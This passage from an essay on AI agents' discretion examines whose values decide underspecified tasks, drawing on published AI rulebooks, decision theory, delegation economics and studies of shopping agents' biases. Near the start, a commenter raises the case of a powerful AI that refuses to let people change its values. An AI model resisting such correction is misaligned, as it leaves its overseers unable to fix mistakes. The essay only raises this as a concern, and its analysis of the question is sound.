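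He would rather align AI to an impartial, publicly accessible constitution. He expects its values to be more liberal and humane than one leader's wishes, partly because people want to look good when they state their values, and partly because a large and varied group is unlikely to agree on values that favor a few of its members. The AI could refuse requests, but it wouldn't try to right wrongs that nobody had asked it to address. If it were even slightly unsure about an action, it could ask for clarification, and the people working with it could veto its actions. The constitution would probably also need an amendment procedure.

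Millidge assumes that developers can reliably instill the values they choose. One commenter objected that if those values later turned out to be poor, a powerful AI that wouldn't let people change them could make the mistake permanent. An amendment procedure would help only if the AI complied with it.

The argument is strongest when applied to coups and other attempts to seize power. It is weaker for ordinary errands, because booking a team dinner doesn't help anyone escape the law, and people who agree about free speech may still disagree about spending $15 a head on a colleague's meal. An agent required to ask whenever it had the slightest doubt would also be useless for most errands. But because people can't object to a rule they have never seen, Millidge's case for openness applies to small choices too.

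### Anthropic's and OpenAI's written rules

Two AI companies have published long documents of roughly this kind, though they wrote the rules themselves. Anthropic released the current version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026. (Carlsmith is the philosopher who argued for AI that follows instructions safely.) According to *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues), it is 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude itself.

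OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026. It now centers on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a set of principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI cut back its guidance on loving humanity and being curious as part of retiring "style guidance", since he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.

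On underspecified instructions, the two documents are closer than that contrast suggests.

| Matter | Claude's constitution | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated standards | Attend to "underlying goals and unstated standards", and read instructions neither too literally nor too loosely | Follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, as well as relevant social and professional norms |
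| Assumptions | In long tasks, make choices clear and reversible where possible | Separate what the user said from what the model inferred, and don't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference |
| Side effects | Stay within what the principal asked for and authorized, with special caution about destructive actions | Control and report side effects, and treat them as real even in what looks like a test, unless told otherwise |
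| Clarification | Find ways to ask without stopping all work, and pause above all before a destructive step | State the assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly |

Under either document, the agent should probably check with the manager before paying the nonrefundable $100 deposit. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a similar example from the Model Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed.

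The email to the team closely resembles another of OpenAI's examples. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model must not reveal the pregnancy she confided in a different conversation. KIberblick quotes the general rule that a model shouldn't use or mention context "merely because it is available". An agent that followed this rule would leave the colleague's diet out of the email.

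Suppose the manager asked for a cheap lunch last month. In an assistance game, the agent would then consider it more likely that the manager is cost-minded. Under the Model Spec, the agent shouldn't treat the request as a standing preference unless the manager asked it to. This protects people from an agent that reads too much into a passing remark, but it may make the agent's guesses slightly less accurate. OpenAI decided how to balance that protection against accuracy when it wrote the rule.

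The documents help less with the choice of restaurant. In its constitution, Anthropic wants Claude to treat people other than its principals with decency and care. OpenAI includes attention to the people affected in its definition of care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Both give the agent a reason to consider the vegan colleague, but no figure for how much her dinner is worth. Even if the better restaurant cost $75 a head, adding $280 to the bill instead of $120, a careful reader of either document couldn't say which restaurant the agent should book.

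Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the new Model Spec. He writes that in many of its examples, several considerations support the same answer, so readers learn little from them about hard cases. The pregnancy example is one of these, because hardly anyone would want the model to mention the pregnancy.

OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should help users reflect, and not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision they have already made. That advice is sensible when the user is available to reflect, but if the manager has boarded a plane and the restaurants are filling up, the agent has little except its prediction to base its choice on.

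A reader also can't assume that an agent will behave as its developer has written. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well they follow it. The web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar warning, along with a note that some of the company's specialized models don't fully fit the document. Publishing the intended values at least gives outsiders something to test the models against. A manager who wants to learn what an agent does with the $120 would also need results from tests of choices like that one.

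### The charge of developer-imposed values

Critics can treat these documents as an admission, because a company that publishes 84 pages on its model's values can hardly claim to offer a neutral conduit. In OpenAI's account, as summarized by Newsroom America, OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Companies that build applications direct those applications within the boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. On 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that people might accept an AI that nudges them toward values they like, but might not want to use one whose makers had very different philosophical commitments.

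A defender of this view can admit that the company's values influence what the agent does but deny that this is a fault. If some value will fill a gap whatever the company does, a company that publishes nothing has just as much influence and is less open about it. That is a fair answer for gaps that nobody else can fill. But when the manager's purposes settle the matter, or the manager has time to answer a question, the company can't justify using its own preference by saying that some value had to fill the gap.

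Defenders also point out that users can override defaults. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the rules in the Model Spec are defaults that users and application builders can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Since the October revision, users can even override the rule about controlling side effects. Experiments are needed to show how reliably agents obey such overrides, but even if agents always obey, users have to notice a default to change it. The defenders' reply works well for budget and tone, which people often think about, but it does little for a manager who has forgotten that someone on the team is vegan. The company that built the booking application may also have changed the default before the manager started using it.

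Competition also lets a manager who dislikes one company's values use another company's agent, but each product comes with a whole set of defaults, and nobody can combine one company's privacy rules with another's attitude to money. The manager's employer may have chosen the product, and the vegan colleague had no say. The alternatives may also be similar. Buyl and colleagues found that three commercial models' rankings of principles were closer to one another than to those of human annotators, and MacAskill and Davidson expect only a handful of leading companies, which may copy each other.

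MacAskill and Davidson's appeal to competition is also in tension with their main argument. If competition forced companies to give customers the defaults they wanted, the charge of imposing values would be much weaker, but developers would have little left to choose. MacAskill and Davidson think developers do have some choice, and where they do, competition can't guarantee that the values are the customers' own.

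The remaining reply is that the public could help write the rules. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a military AI whose rules for helping with operations were developed through bipartisan consultation and public testing. They also propose "compromise alignment", in which developers work out in advance what a broad coalition of powerful groups would accept, and ideally let those groups verify that the AI complies. This might have helped in a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. But the proposed coalition consists of those with "hard power", so it could easily leave out people without it.

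In principle, public rule-making answers the charge better than overrides or competition. If a fair and binding process set the rules, the values would no longer be the developer's, though people who voted against them would still have to live with them, as with laws. Present practice falls well short. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the new Model Spec, but the company decides which comments to act on.

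A public process could settle general rules, such as not revealing someone's pregnancy to her colleagues, but it couldn't set a price for every dinner. Smaller groups could make some of those decisions themselves. The manager's company, for example, could ask its staff how much to spend on dietary needs and give the agent the figure.

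## When a choice of means expresses values, and whose they are

Some choices of means involve values and others don't, and the four positions differ partly over how to tell them apart. Suppose the staff agree to spend up to an extra $15 per person on dietary needs, so the agent books the restaurant with the vegan menu. It may still have to choose between two identical tables. Nobody would want the staff to vote on that choice, which would reveal little about the agent's values.

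### Picking and choosing

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. People *choose* when they take an option because they prefer it to the others, and *pick* when they take one despite having no preference among them. In *Opting* (1985), Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of someone reaching into a bowl of candies that all look the same to them. The person wants a candy but has no reason to take one instead of another.

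An agent can pick between equally good options without ranking them. If tables 12 and 14 would do equally well, it can reserve whichever one the booking page lists first. This is a problem for an argument that Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) make in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* against Joseph Pitt's defense of the neutrality thesis. Pitt held that people appeal to values when they decide, and that a bridge has no values because it never decides anything. Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that AI does make decisions, and that decisions assume a ranking of options and therefore values.

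Their main conclusion is the more modest one that AI *can* embody moral values. They cite experiments with text-based games in which agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. These experiments are good evidence that developers can put values into an agent's choices, but they don't show that every choice expresses values.

Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking isn't always trivial. It requires only that the person has no preference, and a great deal may still depend on the result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, suggests that people may pick even in the voting booth. A voter with no preference between two candidates for county judge might mark the top name, but the candidates care who wins, and the people who later appear in that court may care too.

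An agent's choices can also have a combined effect that one person's don't, because many people may use the same agent. If ten thousand managers each chose between two equally good restaurants, they would probably split their bookings. If they all used the same agent, which always took the first listing, one restaurant would get every booking. The managers would have no complaint, and the agent need not favor either restaurant, but the owner of the one without bookings would have good reason to object.

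### The zone of indifference

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company from 1927 to 1948, developed an early theory of when people let others decide for them. His company's lines transmitted whatever callers said, but he thought people followed orders less faithfully. Walsh and Brady, in *Chester Barnard revisited* (2019), quote him on "how generally orders are disobeyed". In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Barnard argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. Organizations still work, he argued, partly because each employee has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they follow without question.

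The economist Herbert Simon, who drew heavily on Barnard, formally modeled a similar idea in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), which compares two contracts. In a sales contract, the parties agree in advance on exactly what one will do for the other. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer decide later, within limits, what the work will be. This suits both if the employer doesn't yet know which task will be most useful and the worker doesn't much mind which it is.

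Barnard's zone of indifference belongs to the person who takes orders, but the person who gives them has one too. A manager who asks an agent to arrange a dinner doesn't mind which browser it uses. On such matters, the agent can't substitute its own preferences for the manager's, because the manager has none.

A choice can matter to other people even when the manager is indifferent to it. Suppose the manager is free all evening and doesn't mind whether dinner starts at six or seven. If the agent takes the first hour the calendar tool suggests, the result matters no more to the manager than the choice of candy did, but either the colleague with the six o'clock meeting or the one with a child at home will miss part of the dinner.

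Whether the agent has brought in a value of its own depends on why the manager doesn't mind. If the manager has only forgotten about the child and isn't indifferent, an agent that takes the child into account is serving the manager's purposes. If the manager knows about the child and doesn't care, an agent that ignores the child is acting on the manager's attitude, while one that gives the child some weight is adding a value from somewhere else. An agent can therefore treat other people badly without having any values of its own. But treating the hour as a mere pick means counting only the manager's preferences, which is a value judgment whoever makes it.

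*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies Barnard's "zone of indifference" to AI agents. In current systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of the zone, and the agent complies with any request within them. Barnard thought an employee's zone depended on how far the rewards of the job outweighed its burdens, but the width of an AI agent's zone depends largely on its developer. A wide zone can be dangerous when agents pass work along a chain, because small misunderstandings and harms can spread quickly, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". Such an agent would be more like a conduit than most, and the paper treats this as a fault. It proposes agents that can recognize when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then challenge it or ask a person to check.

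### Hard choices

Sometimes the manager cares a great deal about a choice, but the manager's values still don't settle it. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such cases hard choices. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she argues that there can be two options where neither is better than the other and yet they aren't equally good, and she describes such options as "on a par".

Her argument relies on small improvements. Suppose the manager thinks carefully about the $40 restaurant and the $55 restaurant with the vegan menu, and can't say that either is better. If they were exactly equal, any small advantage would break the tie. But if the cheaper restaurant lowers its price by a dollar, the manager still can't say that it is better, which suggests that the two were never equal. Unlike someone picking between identical candies, the manager has strong reasons of different kinds on each side.

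John Broome instead attributes these cases to vagueness about what counts as "better", and a skeptic might say that the manager has a preference but hasn't discovered it yet. If the skeptic is right, an agent that understood the manager well enough could find the preference and act on it, but if the restaurants are on a par, there is no preference to find. Ruth Chang thinks people can resolve a hard choice by committing to one option, and that in doing so they partly determine what kind of people they are. By booking the more expensive restaurant, the manager might become someone who puts inclusion before cost. If an agent books it before the manager has chosen, it takes that decision away from the manager, even if the manager is happy with the result.

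An agent that scores every option would never notice that the choice was hard. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that within rational choice theory no choice is difficult in principle. Someone who only wants to maximize a quantity may find the calculation hard, but once they finish it they know what to do. An agent that rates the cheaper restaurant 7.6 and the other 6.9 picks the cheaper one. But to produce these ratings, the agent needed a scale that converts both $15 and a vegan dinner into points, and that scale can't have come from the manager, who couldn't say which mattered more.

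The agent doesn't have to use a scale like this. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) lists four things people can do when their reasons don't single out an option: pick, randomize, defer or judge. An agent could defer to the manager by asking, or it could toss a coin. A coin toss would be absurd if one of the restaurants cost $300 a head, so the agent would first have to rule out clearly worse options. But it could use the manager's own values to do this, then toss the coin between the remaining restaurants. That may be a poor way to choose a colleague's dinner, but it wouldn't favor either restaurant.

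### How far an agent's preferences reach the outcome

When the principal's values do settle what would be best, economists can calculate how much an agent with different preferences changes the result. Bengt Holmström pioneered this kind of analysis in the 1970s and 1980s. In a standard version of his model, the best action for the principal is a number, t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal doesn't know t in advance. The agent learns it during the task but would prefer t + b, where b is the agent's bias. If the agent chooses a, the principal's loss is (a − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

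For the team dinner, let 0 stand for $30 a head and 1 for $80. The right amount to spend depends on facts that the manager hasn't looked into, such as what the nearby kitchens can cook for a vegan. The agent works out the right amount but likes to spend $5 more, so b is 0.1. The manager has three options:

- **Fix the price.** The best fixed price is the midpoint, $55. The average loss is the variance of t, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.
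- **Let the agent decide.** The agent always spends $5 too much, so the loss is b², or 0.010.
- **Set a ceiling.** The agent spends t + b unless that exceeds the ceiling, in which case it spends exactly the ceiling. The best ceiling is 1 − b, or $75, and the average loss is b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0087.

The formula for the ceiling comes from dividing the dinners into two groups. If t is below 1 − 2b, the agent can spend what it likes, and the loss is b². This happens with probability 1 − 2b. If t is higher, the agent spends 1 − b, while the right amount lies somewhere between b below that figure and b above it. These dinners contribute 2b³/3 to the average loss. The total is

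b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

No other ceiling does better, because 1 − b is exactly the average of the right amounts for the dinners that the ceiling affects.

| Agent's bias | Loss with a fixed price of $55 | Loss with a free agent | Loss with the best ceiling | Best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 0.083 | 0 | 0 | $80 |
| $5 (b = 0.1) | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | $75 |
| $15 (b = 0.3) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | $65 |
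| $25 (b = 0.5) | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | $55 |

If the bias is only $5, the manager does far better with a free agent than with a fixed price, because the agent's knowledge is worth much more than its bias costs. The advantage disappears when the bias reaches about $14. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites the economist Wouter Dessein's more general result that delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

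The ceiling does little to correct a small bias. For four dinners out of five, the right amount is below $70, and the agent still spends $5 too much. A manager who gets a bill for $60 a head can't tell from the bill that $55 would have been better. *Behavioural feasible set* also describes a distinction by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. The agent has real authority over most of the dinners, even though the manager has formal authority over all of them. An agent that only suggests three restaurants can also have real authority if the manager knows nothing about the others.

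When the bias b is 0, the agent has the discretion to book anything from $30 to $80 a head, and over a year its bookings will cover the whole range. But they vary only with the circumstances and what the manager would want in those circumstances, so the agent's discretion adds no preference that differs from the manager's. This counts against the claim that more discretion always means more of the agent's own values, since the effect of discretion also depends on the bias.

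One objection is that no real agent has a bias of exactly zero. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which explains that a principal's control is incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". This is surely true of human agents, who get tired and may favor a cousin's restaurant. An AI agent's training may give it other biases, and its developer may have commercial reasons to add some. How large these biases are, and whether developers can remove them, are empirical questions that can't be answered with the model, because it takes b as given.

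As a further simplification, the model assumes that the principal's right action always exists, which isn't true if two restaurants are on a par. It also assumes that the agent observes t perfectly, so the agent never has to fall back on a prior about what managers want. Only the principal's losses count, so a dinner that suits the manager has zero loss even if it is miserable for the vegan colleague.

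To find the best ceiling, the principal must also know the agent's bias and how often each value of t occurs. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who has no reliable estimate of how often different circumstances will arise. This principal can't minimize the average loss, so it tries to minimize the largest regret in any circumstance. The best rule then sets the limits on the agent's discretion partly at random. In the dinner example, a manager who knew little about local prices might vary the ceiling instead of relying on one figure that could be badly wrong.

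### What "its own values" can mean

An agent with no bias might still have values of its own, depending on what "values of its own" means. Some people mean a stable tendency in the agent's choices. MacAskill and Davidson define an AI's character this way, so their case for choosing an agent's values openly depends on this meaning. An agent with discretion will nearly always have such tendencies, because any system that treats similar requests alike has them, and researchers can measure them. But an agent could avoid them by asking the user or tossing a coin whenever the user's values didn't settle a choice.

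A stable tendency is also weaker evidence of an agent's own values than it may seem. An agent that always reserves the first of two identical tables has a stable tendency, but it would be odd to say that it values low table numbers. The unbiased agent in Holmström's model has a very strong tendency to book whatever suits the manager, but that tendency comes from the manager's preferences. A supporter of the tool view could accept both examples without changing their view.

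Other people mean by "values" the criteria an agent uses in deciding. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) adopts the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Its example is someone looking for a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. The restaurant needs to be open, which is only a practical requirement. The person also wants it to be intimate, and this counts as a value because intimacy is part of what they cherish about the friendship.

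When someone delegates a choice, the same criterion can be a value for one party and only a means to an end for the other. The manager may want a good vegan menu because everyone on the team should be able to enjoy the evening, while the agent looks for one only because the manager wants it. The manager's value then determines the booking, even though the agent doesn't share it. An agent's choices can follow the user's intent only if this is possible, and Taylor's definition doesn't rule it out.

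The view that filling gaps always takes value judgments also relies on this meaning. Its supporters need cases in which the agent must use a criterion that the user did not supply, and hard choices are probably their best examples. If the manager's values leave the two restaurants on a par, an agent that books the more expensive one for the colleague's sake has gone beyond those values. But it could have asked, or tossed a coin. An agent can therefore have discretion over something that matters without using a criterion of its own, although if it can't ask and won't leave the choice to chance, it will need some criterion from outside the user's values.

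In a more demanding sense, a value is a commitment that the system itself holds. A human assistant committed to including everyone might regret a dinner at which a colleague could eat only bread, and might argue with the manager who ordered the food. Pitt similarly defined a value as the endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. A system can exercise discretion without holding such commitments. A navigation program chooses among thousands of routes without endorsing any of them, and Carlsmith's instruction-following AI could make much more complicated choices without caring about the results. Swoboda and Lauwaert set a lower standard, attributing values to a system based on the function that values serve in ranking options and guiding choices.

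None of the four positions depends on agents holding commitments. If agents do hold them, the tool view is the most vulnerable, because it is harder to regard something as a mere tool if it has commitments its user doesn't share. Some developers want a model to behave reliably and also hope it will come to hold good values as its own, as Anthropic does with Claude. But a company could publish rules for spending and privacy, and train an agent to follow them, without the agent being committed to anything.

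An AI agent's "own" values can also mean values that come from the developer or the training data rather than from the user. "Own" is a misleading word for these, but they are the values critics have in mind when they say developers impose their values on users. The reply that the agent is a neutral conduit works only if these values don't affect what the agent does. The view that developers should choose the values openly also relies on this meaning, because it assumes developers can influence how an agent fills gaps in the user's instructions.

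If anything an agent gets from training counts as its developer's values, then its discretion always expresses those values, but so does almost everything else it does. An agent learns what "dinner" means from its training data, and its developer trained it to obey. Even an agent with no bias would be acting on its developer's values in this sense, much as an honest accountant acts on values she learned from her parents. People who accuse a company of imposing its outlook aren't objecting to this.

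A more useful comparison is between the agent's choice and the one the user's values would have favored if the user had known the options. The developer's values have displaced the user's only if these choices differ because of the agent's training or design. Discretion doesn't necessarily have this effect, and an unbiased agent would never have it where the user's values settle the matter. In a hard choice, the user's values don't settle which option is best, so they provide no answer to compare with the agent's. If the agent neither asks the user nor chooses at random, its training or design must determine the choice.

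Users can also adopt values that came from elsewhere. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what mattered to them in difficult situations, such as advising someone about an abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given context. About 89 percent thought the resulting map of values was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted wisest. Klingefjord and colleagues want AI systems to draw on such values because a user may not know everything that matters in a situation. A system could then raise a consideration the user had missed but would agree with.

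An agent that reminds the manager about the vegan colleague does something similar. If the manager replies, "Of course, book the other place," the manager has made the decision, though the agent prompted it. If the agent books the more expensive restaurant without asking, and the manager would have agreed, it has correctly guessed what the manager wanted. If the manager would have refused, the agent has acted on someone else's values, although its confirmation message would look the same in both cases.

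## What agents choose when the user is silent

A user can't tell from a confirmation message whose values determined a booking, but comparing how several models handle the same instruction can help. If agents were neutral conduits, like phone companies, the choice of model wouldn't affect what was booked.

When the results differ, the difference can't have come from the user, but it might not come from a value either. Models may follow different conventions, such as whether the day or the month comes first in a date. They may differ by chance, which researchers can check by repeating the task many times. Or one model may have shown poor judgment, for example by misreading a price. Experiments like these can detect values in the sense of stable tendencies to favor one thing people care about over another, but they can't show that a model is committed to anything.

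Comparisons between models can also fail to detect values the models share. If every model has the same preference, swapping one for another won't change the choice, even though the preference didn't come from the user.

### Thirty everyday tasks

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave six language models 30 small tasks, such as dividing students into study groups or adding a tip to a restaurant bill. They based the tasks on news articles, Reddit threads and academic papers about what people were already doing with AI assistants. They assigned each task one of seven values they expected it to bring out: environmentalism, privacy, financial priorities, diversity, heterogeneity, multiculturalism, or community and religion. They counted how often each model chose each option.

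Each model did every task 100 times in August and September 2024, starting afresh each time, and 100 crowdworkers in the United States did every task once. Three tasks show how varied the results were: the tip, a fruit basket that cost $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store, and a battery that cost $15.00 from a retailer that keeps customers' data private or $12.50 from one that sells the data.

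| Who did the task | Average tip | Chose the farmers' market | Chose the private retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 19.1% | 76% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.9% | 5% or less | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.0% | 5% or less | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 5% or less | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 18.0% | 5% or less | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.3% | 5% or less | 100% |

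On 27 of the 30 tasks, at least two models differed from each other by more than chance would explain. On seven tasks, every model differed from every other. All six models differed from the crowdworkers on 21 tasks.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it compares 100 runs of one model with 100 different people. If 76 people choose the farmers' market and 24 choose the chain, all of them may be getting what they want. A model that chose the market in 76 runs out of 100 would match those proportions but still disappoint many of its users, because its choice would not depend on who was asking. Arunasalam and colleagues make the same point, and argue that an assistant should reflect the values of the particular person it is helping. The differences between models are better evidence against the conduit comparison, since the same user could have used any of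 the six.

Some of these differences seem to reflect values. When the models divided ten students into two study groups, GPT-4o mixed strong and weak students, as most people did, and the groups' average scores differed by 4.6 points. The other five models usually separated students by ability, which produced gaps of 17 to 28 points. Parents and teachers disagree about whether to group students this way. The models also differed in how often they paid more for a flight with lower emissions. Claude and Llama 3.1 did so about half the time, Llama 2 and Gemini never did, and 28 percent of the crowdworkers did.

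Other differences are matters of convention. When asked to "standardize" a list of dates, three models put the day first, while most of the American participants put the month first. The tips and the fruit basket are harder to classify. An average tip of 9 percent could reflect stinginess, bad arithmetic or the customs of another country. Arunasalam and colleagues listed the fruit basket under financial priorities, but a buyer might choose the market to support local farmers or to get fresher fruit.

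In April 2025 the researchers tested how much the results depended on the task setup. Rewording the instructions usually made no difference, but changing the order of the options in multiple-choice tasks made all six models choose quite differently. Some of the apparent values were therefore effects of option order. Order can't explain all of them, because 19 of the 30 tasks had no list to reorder, and no order they tried made the models choose as people did.

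In the battery example, a user could not have detected the models' tendency by switching between them, because all six paid for privacy every time. Yet 30 percent of the crowdworkers preferred to save $2.50, and no model would have made that choice for them.

Arunasalam and colleagues ran the main tests in 2024, and developers have released several newer generations of models since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The models also only answered questions and did not act on a website.

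### Shopping for a typical person

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested shopping agents in a mock store that displays eight products in two rows of four, using listings from Amazon. The agent sees a picture of the page and buys one product. The researchers tell it that the shopper hasn't "specified particular requirements" and ask it to use its "best judgment" about what would suit a typical person. The shopper therefore specifies only the kind of product, though the agent does have a standard to apply.

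When the shopper stated a requirement, the newest models nearly always met it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes when told to stay within a budget or to buy a certain color or brand, and Claude Sonnet 4 made a few, all involving color. Without a stated requirement, the same three models differed in what they bought. In 1,000 trials with fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire 45 percent of the time, while the other two bought it about 25 percent of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products between trials, so position on the page can't explain these results.

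To find out what drove the choices, they made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, randomly changing the positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. They then fitted a standard economic model of choice. Each product j gets a score, U_j, which is the sum of contributions from its features, and the probability that the agent buys it is

exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

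A feature that adds β to a product's score therefore multiplies its chances of selling, relative to any other product's, by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224, so a product there is exp(1.224), or about 3.4, times as likely to sell as an identical one directly below it. If all eight products were identical, the top row would get 3.4/(3.4 + 1), or about 77 percent, of the sales. The table lists this share for each model, along with other results derived from the estimates.

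| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row's share of sales if all products are identical | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Best spot, and its share of those sales | Top row, second column (27%) | Top row, first column (37%) | Top row, third column (20%) |
| Price increase that a move to the top row would offset | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Chance of selling, up from 10%, with a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
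| Chance of selling, up from 10%, with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of selling, down from 10%, with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three models preferred lower prices and better ratings, as most shoppers do, but they weighed them differently. GPT-4.1 gave much more weight to a slightly better rating than the other two, so it would serve shoppers who care mainly about ratings better than the others would, but serve those who care mainly about price worse. These weights are values in the sense that they are stable tendencies to favor one thing over another, although they may also reflect different beliefs about the typical person. The response to the "Overall Pick" badge looks more like a belief, since it depends on how much the agent trusts the store's recommendations.

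The agents also made plain mistakes. In another set of tests, eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a product that was 1 percent cheaper in about 9 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose a product rated 0.1 stars higher in about 29 percent of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. Some of the models' explanations dismissed the better offer as a display or pricing error. Paying more for the same product serves no value, so these choices show poor judgment.

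### Whether a position effect is a value

The position effects changed when Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Allouah and colleagues had begun with the preview, and they repeated some of the experiments on the official release with the same shoppers' instructions and products, changing only the products' positions. They estimated that if all eight products were identical, the preview would slightly favor the bottom row, buying from the top about 48 percent of the time, while the official release would clearly favor the top row, buying from it about 64 percent of the time. The best-selling lamp and the best-selling toilet paper also changed.

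All three models favored the top row, which could be sensible because stores often list popular or relevant products first, so a high position may be evidence of quality. The mock store shuffled its products, but the agents had no way to know that. This reasoning doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle columns and Gemini the two on the right. An agent that only treated position as evidence should also be able to ignore it when asked. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, the effect of position hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and it shrank but didn't disappear for Gemini.

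This looks like a quirk, and people have similar ones. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) cites research showing that shoppers look most often at the center of a display and at the middle shelves, but nobody concludes from this that they value those positions. When products carry labels, a model may favor a label rather than a location, so the paper's test distinguishes between the two.

How much a quirk matters depends on what it outweighs. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shoppers, the agents took the first option in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials. When prices were equal, every model strongly favored the first option. But for the models that paid attention to price, a price difference of at most 3.2 percent canceled that advantage. Those models used position much as a person does when picking between identical candies. For GPT-4o mini, the first position was worth 14 percent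 of the price, and for two models that largely ignored price, Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, it was worth more than 80 percent. At that level, the order of the list overrides something nearly every buyer cares about. The audit warns that researchers who infer preferences from an agent's choices must vary the order of the options, or they may mistake an effect of position for a preference.

Even if a position effect isn't a value, it counts against the conduit comparison, because the shopper gets a different product for a reason unrelated to the shopper. It also lets other people influence the purchase. A store can charge sellers for the top row of its listings, and the agent would then favor whoever had paid, even if neither its developer nor its user wanted that.

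### Value conflicts in longer tasks

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured models' values in tasks that take many steps, rather than in a single choice from one page. It tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

To create environments for the agents to work in, one AI system drew themes from existing collections of agent tasks and turned each theme into a small working program, with records to read and tools for changing them. A second system tested each program, and a third repaired whatever failed. Psychologists reviewed the resulting 450 programs and kept 394, covering 16 fields.

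Next, they took 28 lists of values from psychology, with 332 values in all, and drew pairs of values that could conflict. For each pair, an AI system wrote a task in which an agent must favor one value over the other, but the instructions mention neither. For example, an agent might have to give the last delivery slot to either a loyal customer or a new one who has waited longer. Each of the 4,335 tasks comes with two model solutions, one for each value, and a list of actions that distinguish them. An AI judge uses that list to score everything the agent does, not only the result. Psychologists checked the tasks and scoring rules and rewrote some of them.

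Dong and colleagues gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The same model often showed different priorities in the two forms. Their theorem on the difference between a model's values and an agent's establishes only that the two match when the behavior matches, so the evidence for a difference comes from the experiment. The experimental result is a reason for caution about any study based on asking models which of two responses they prefer, as Buyl and colleagues did. A company that wants to know how its agent will treat a vegan colleague should test it by having it book dinners rather than by asking it about inclusion.

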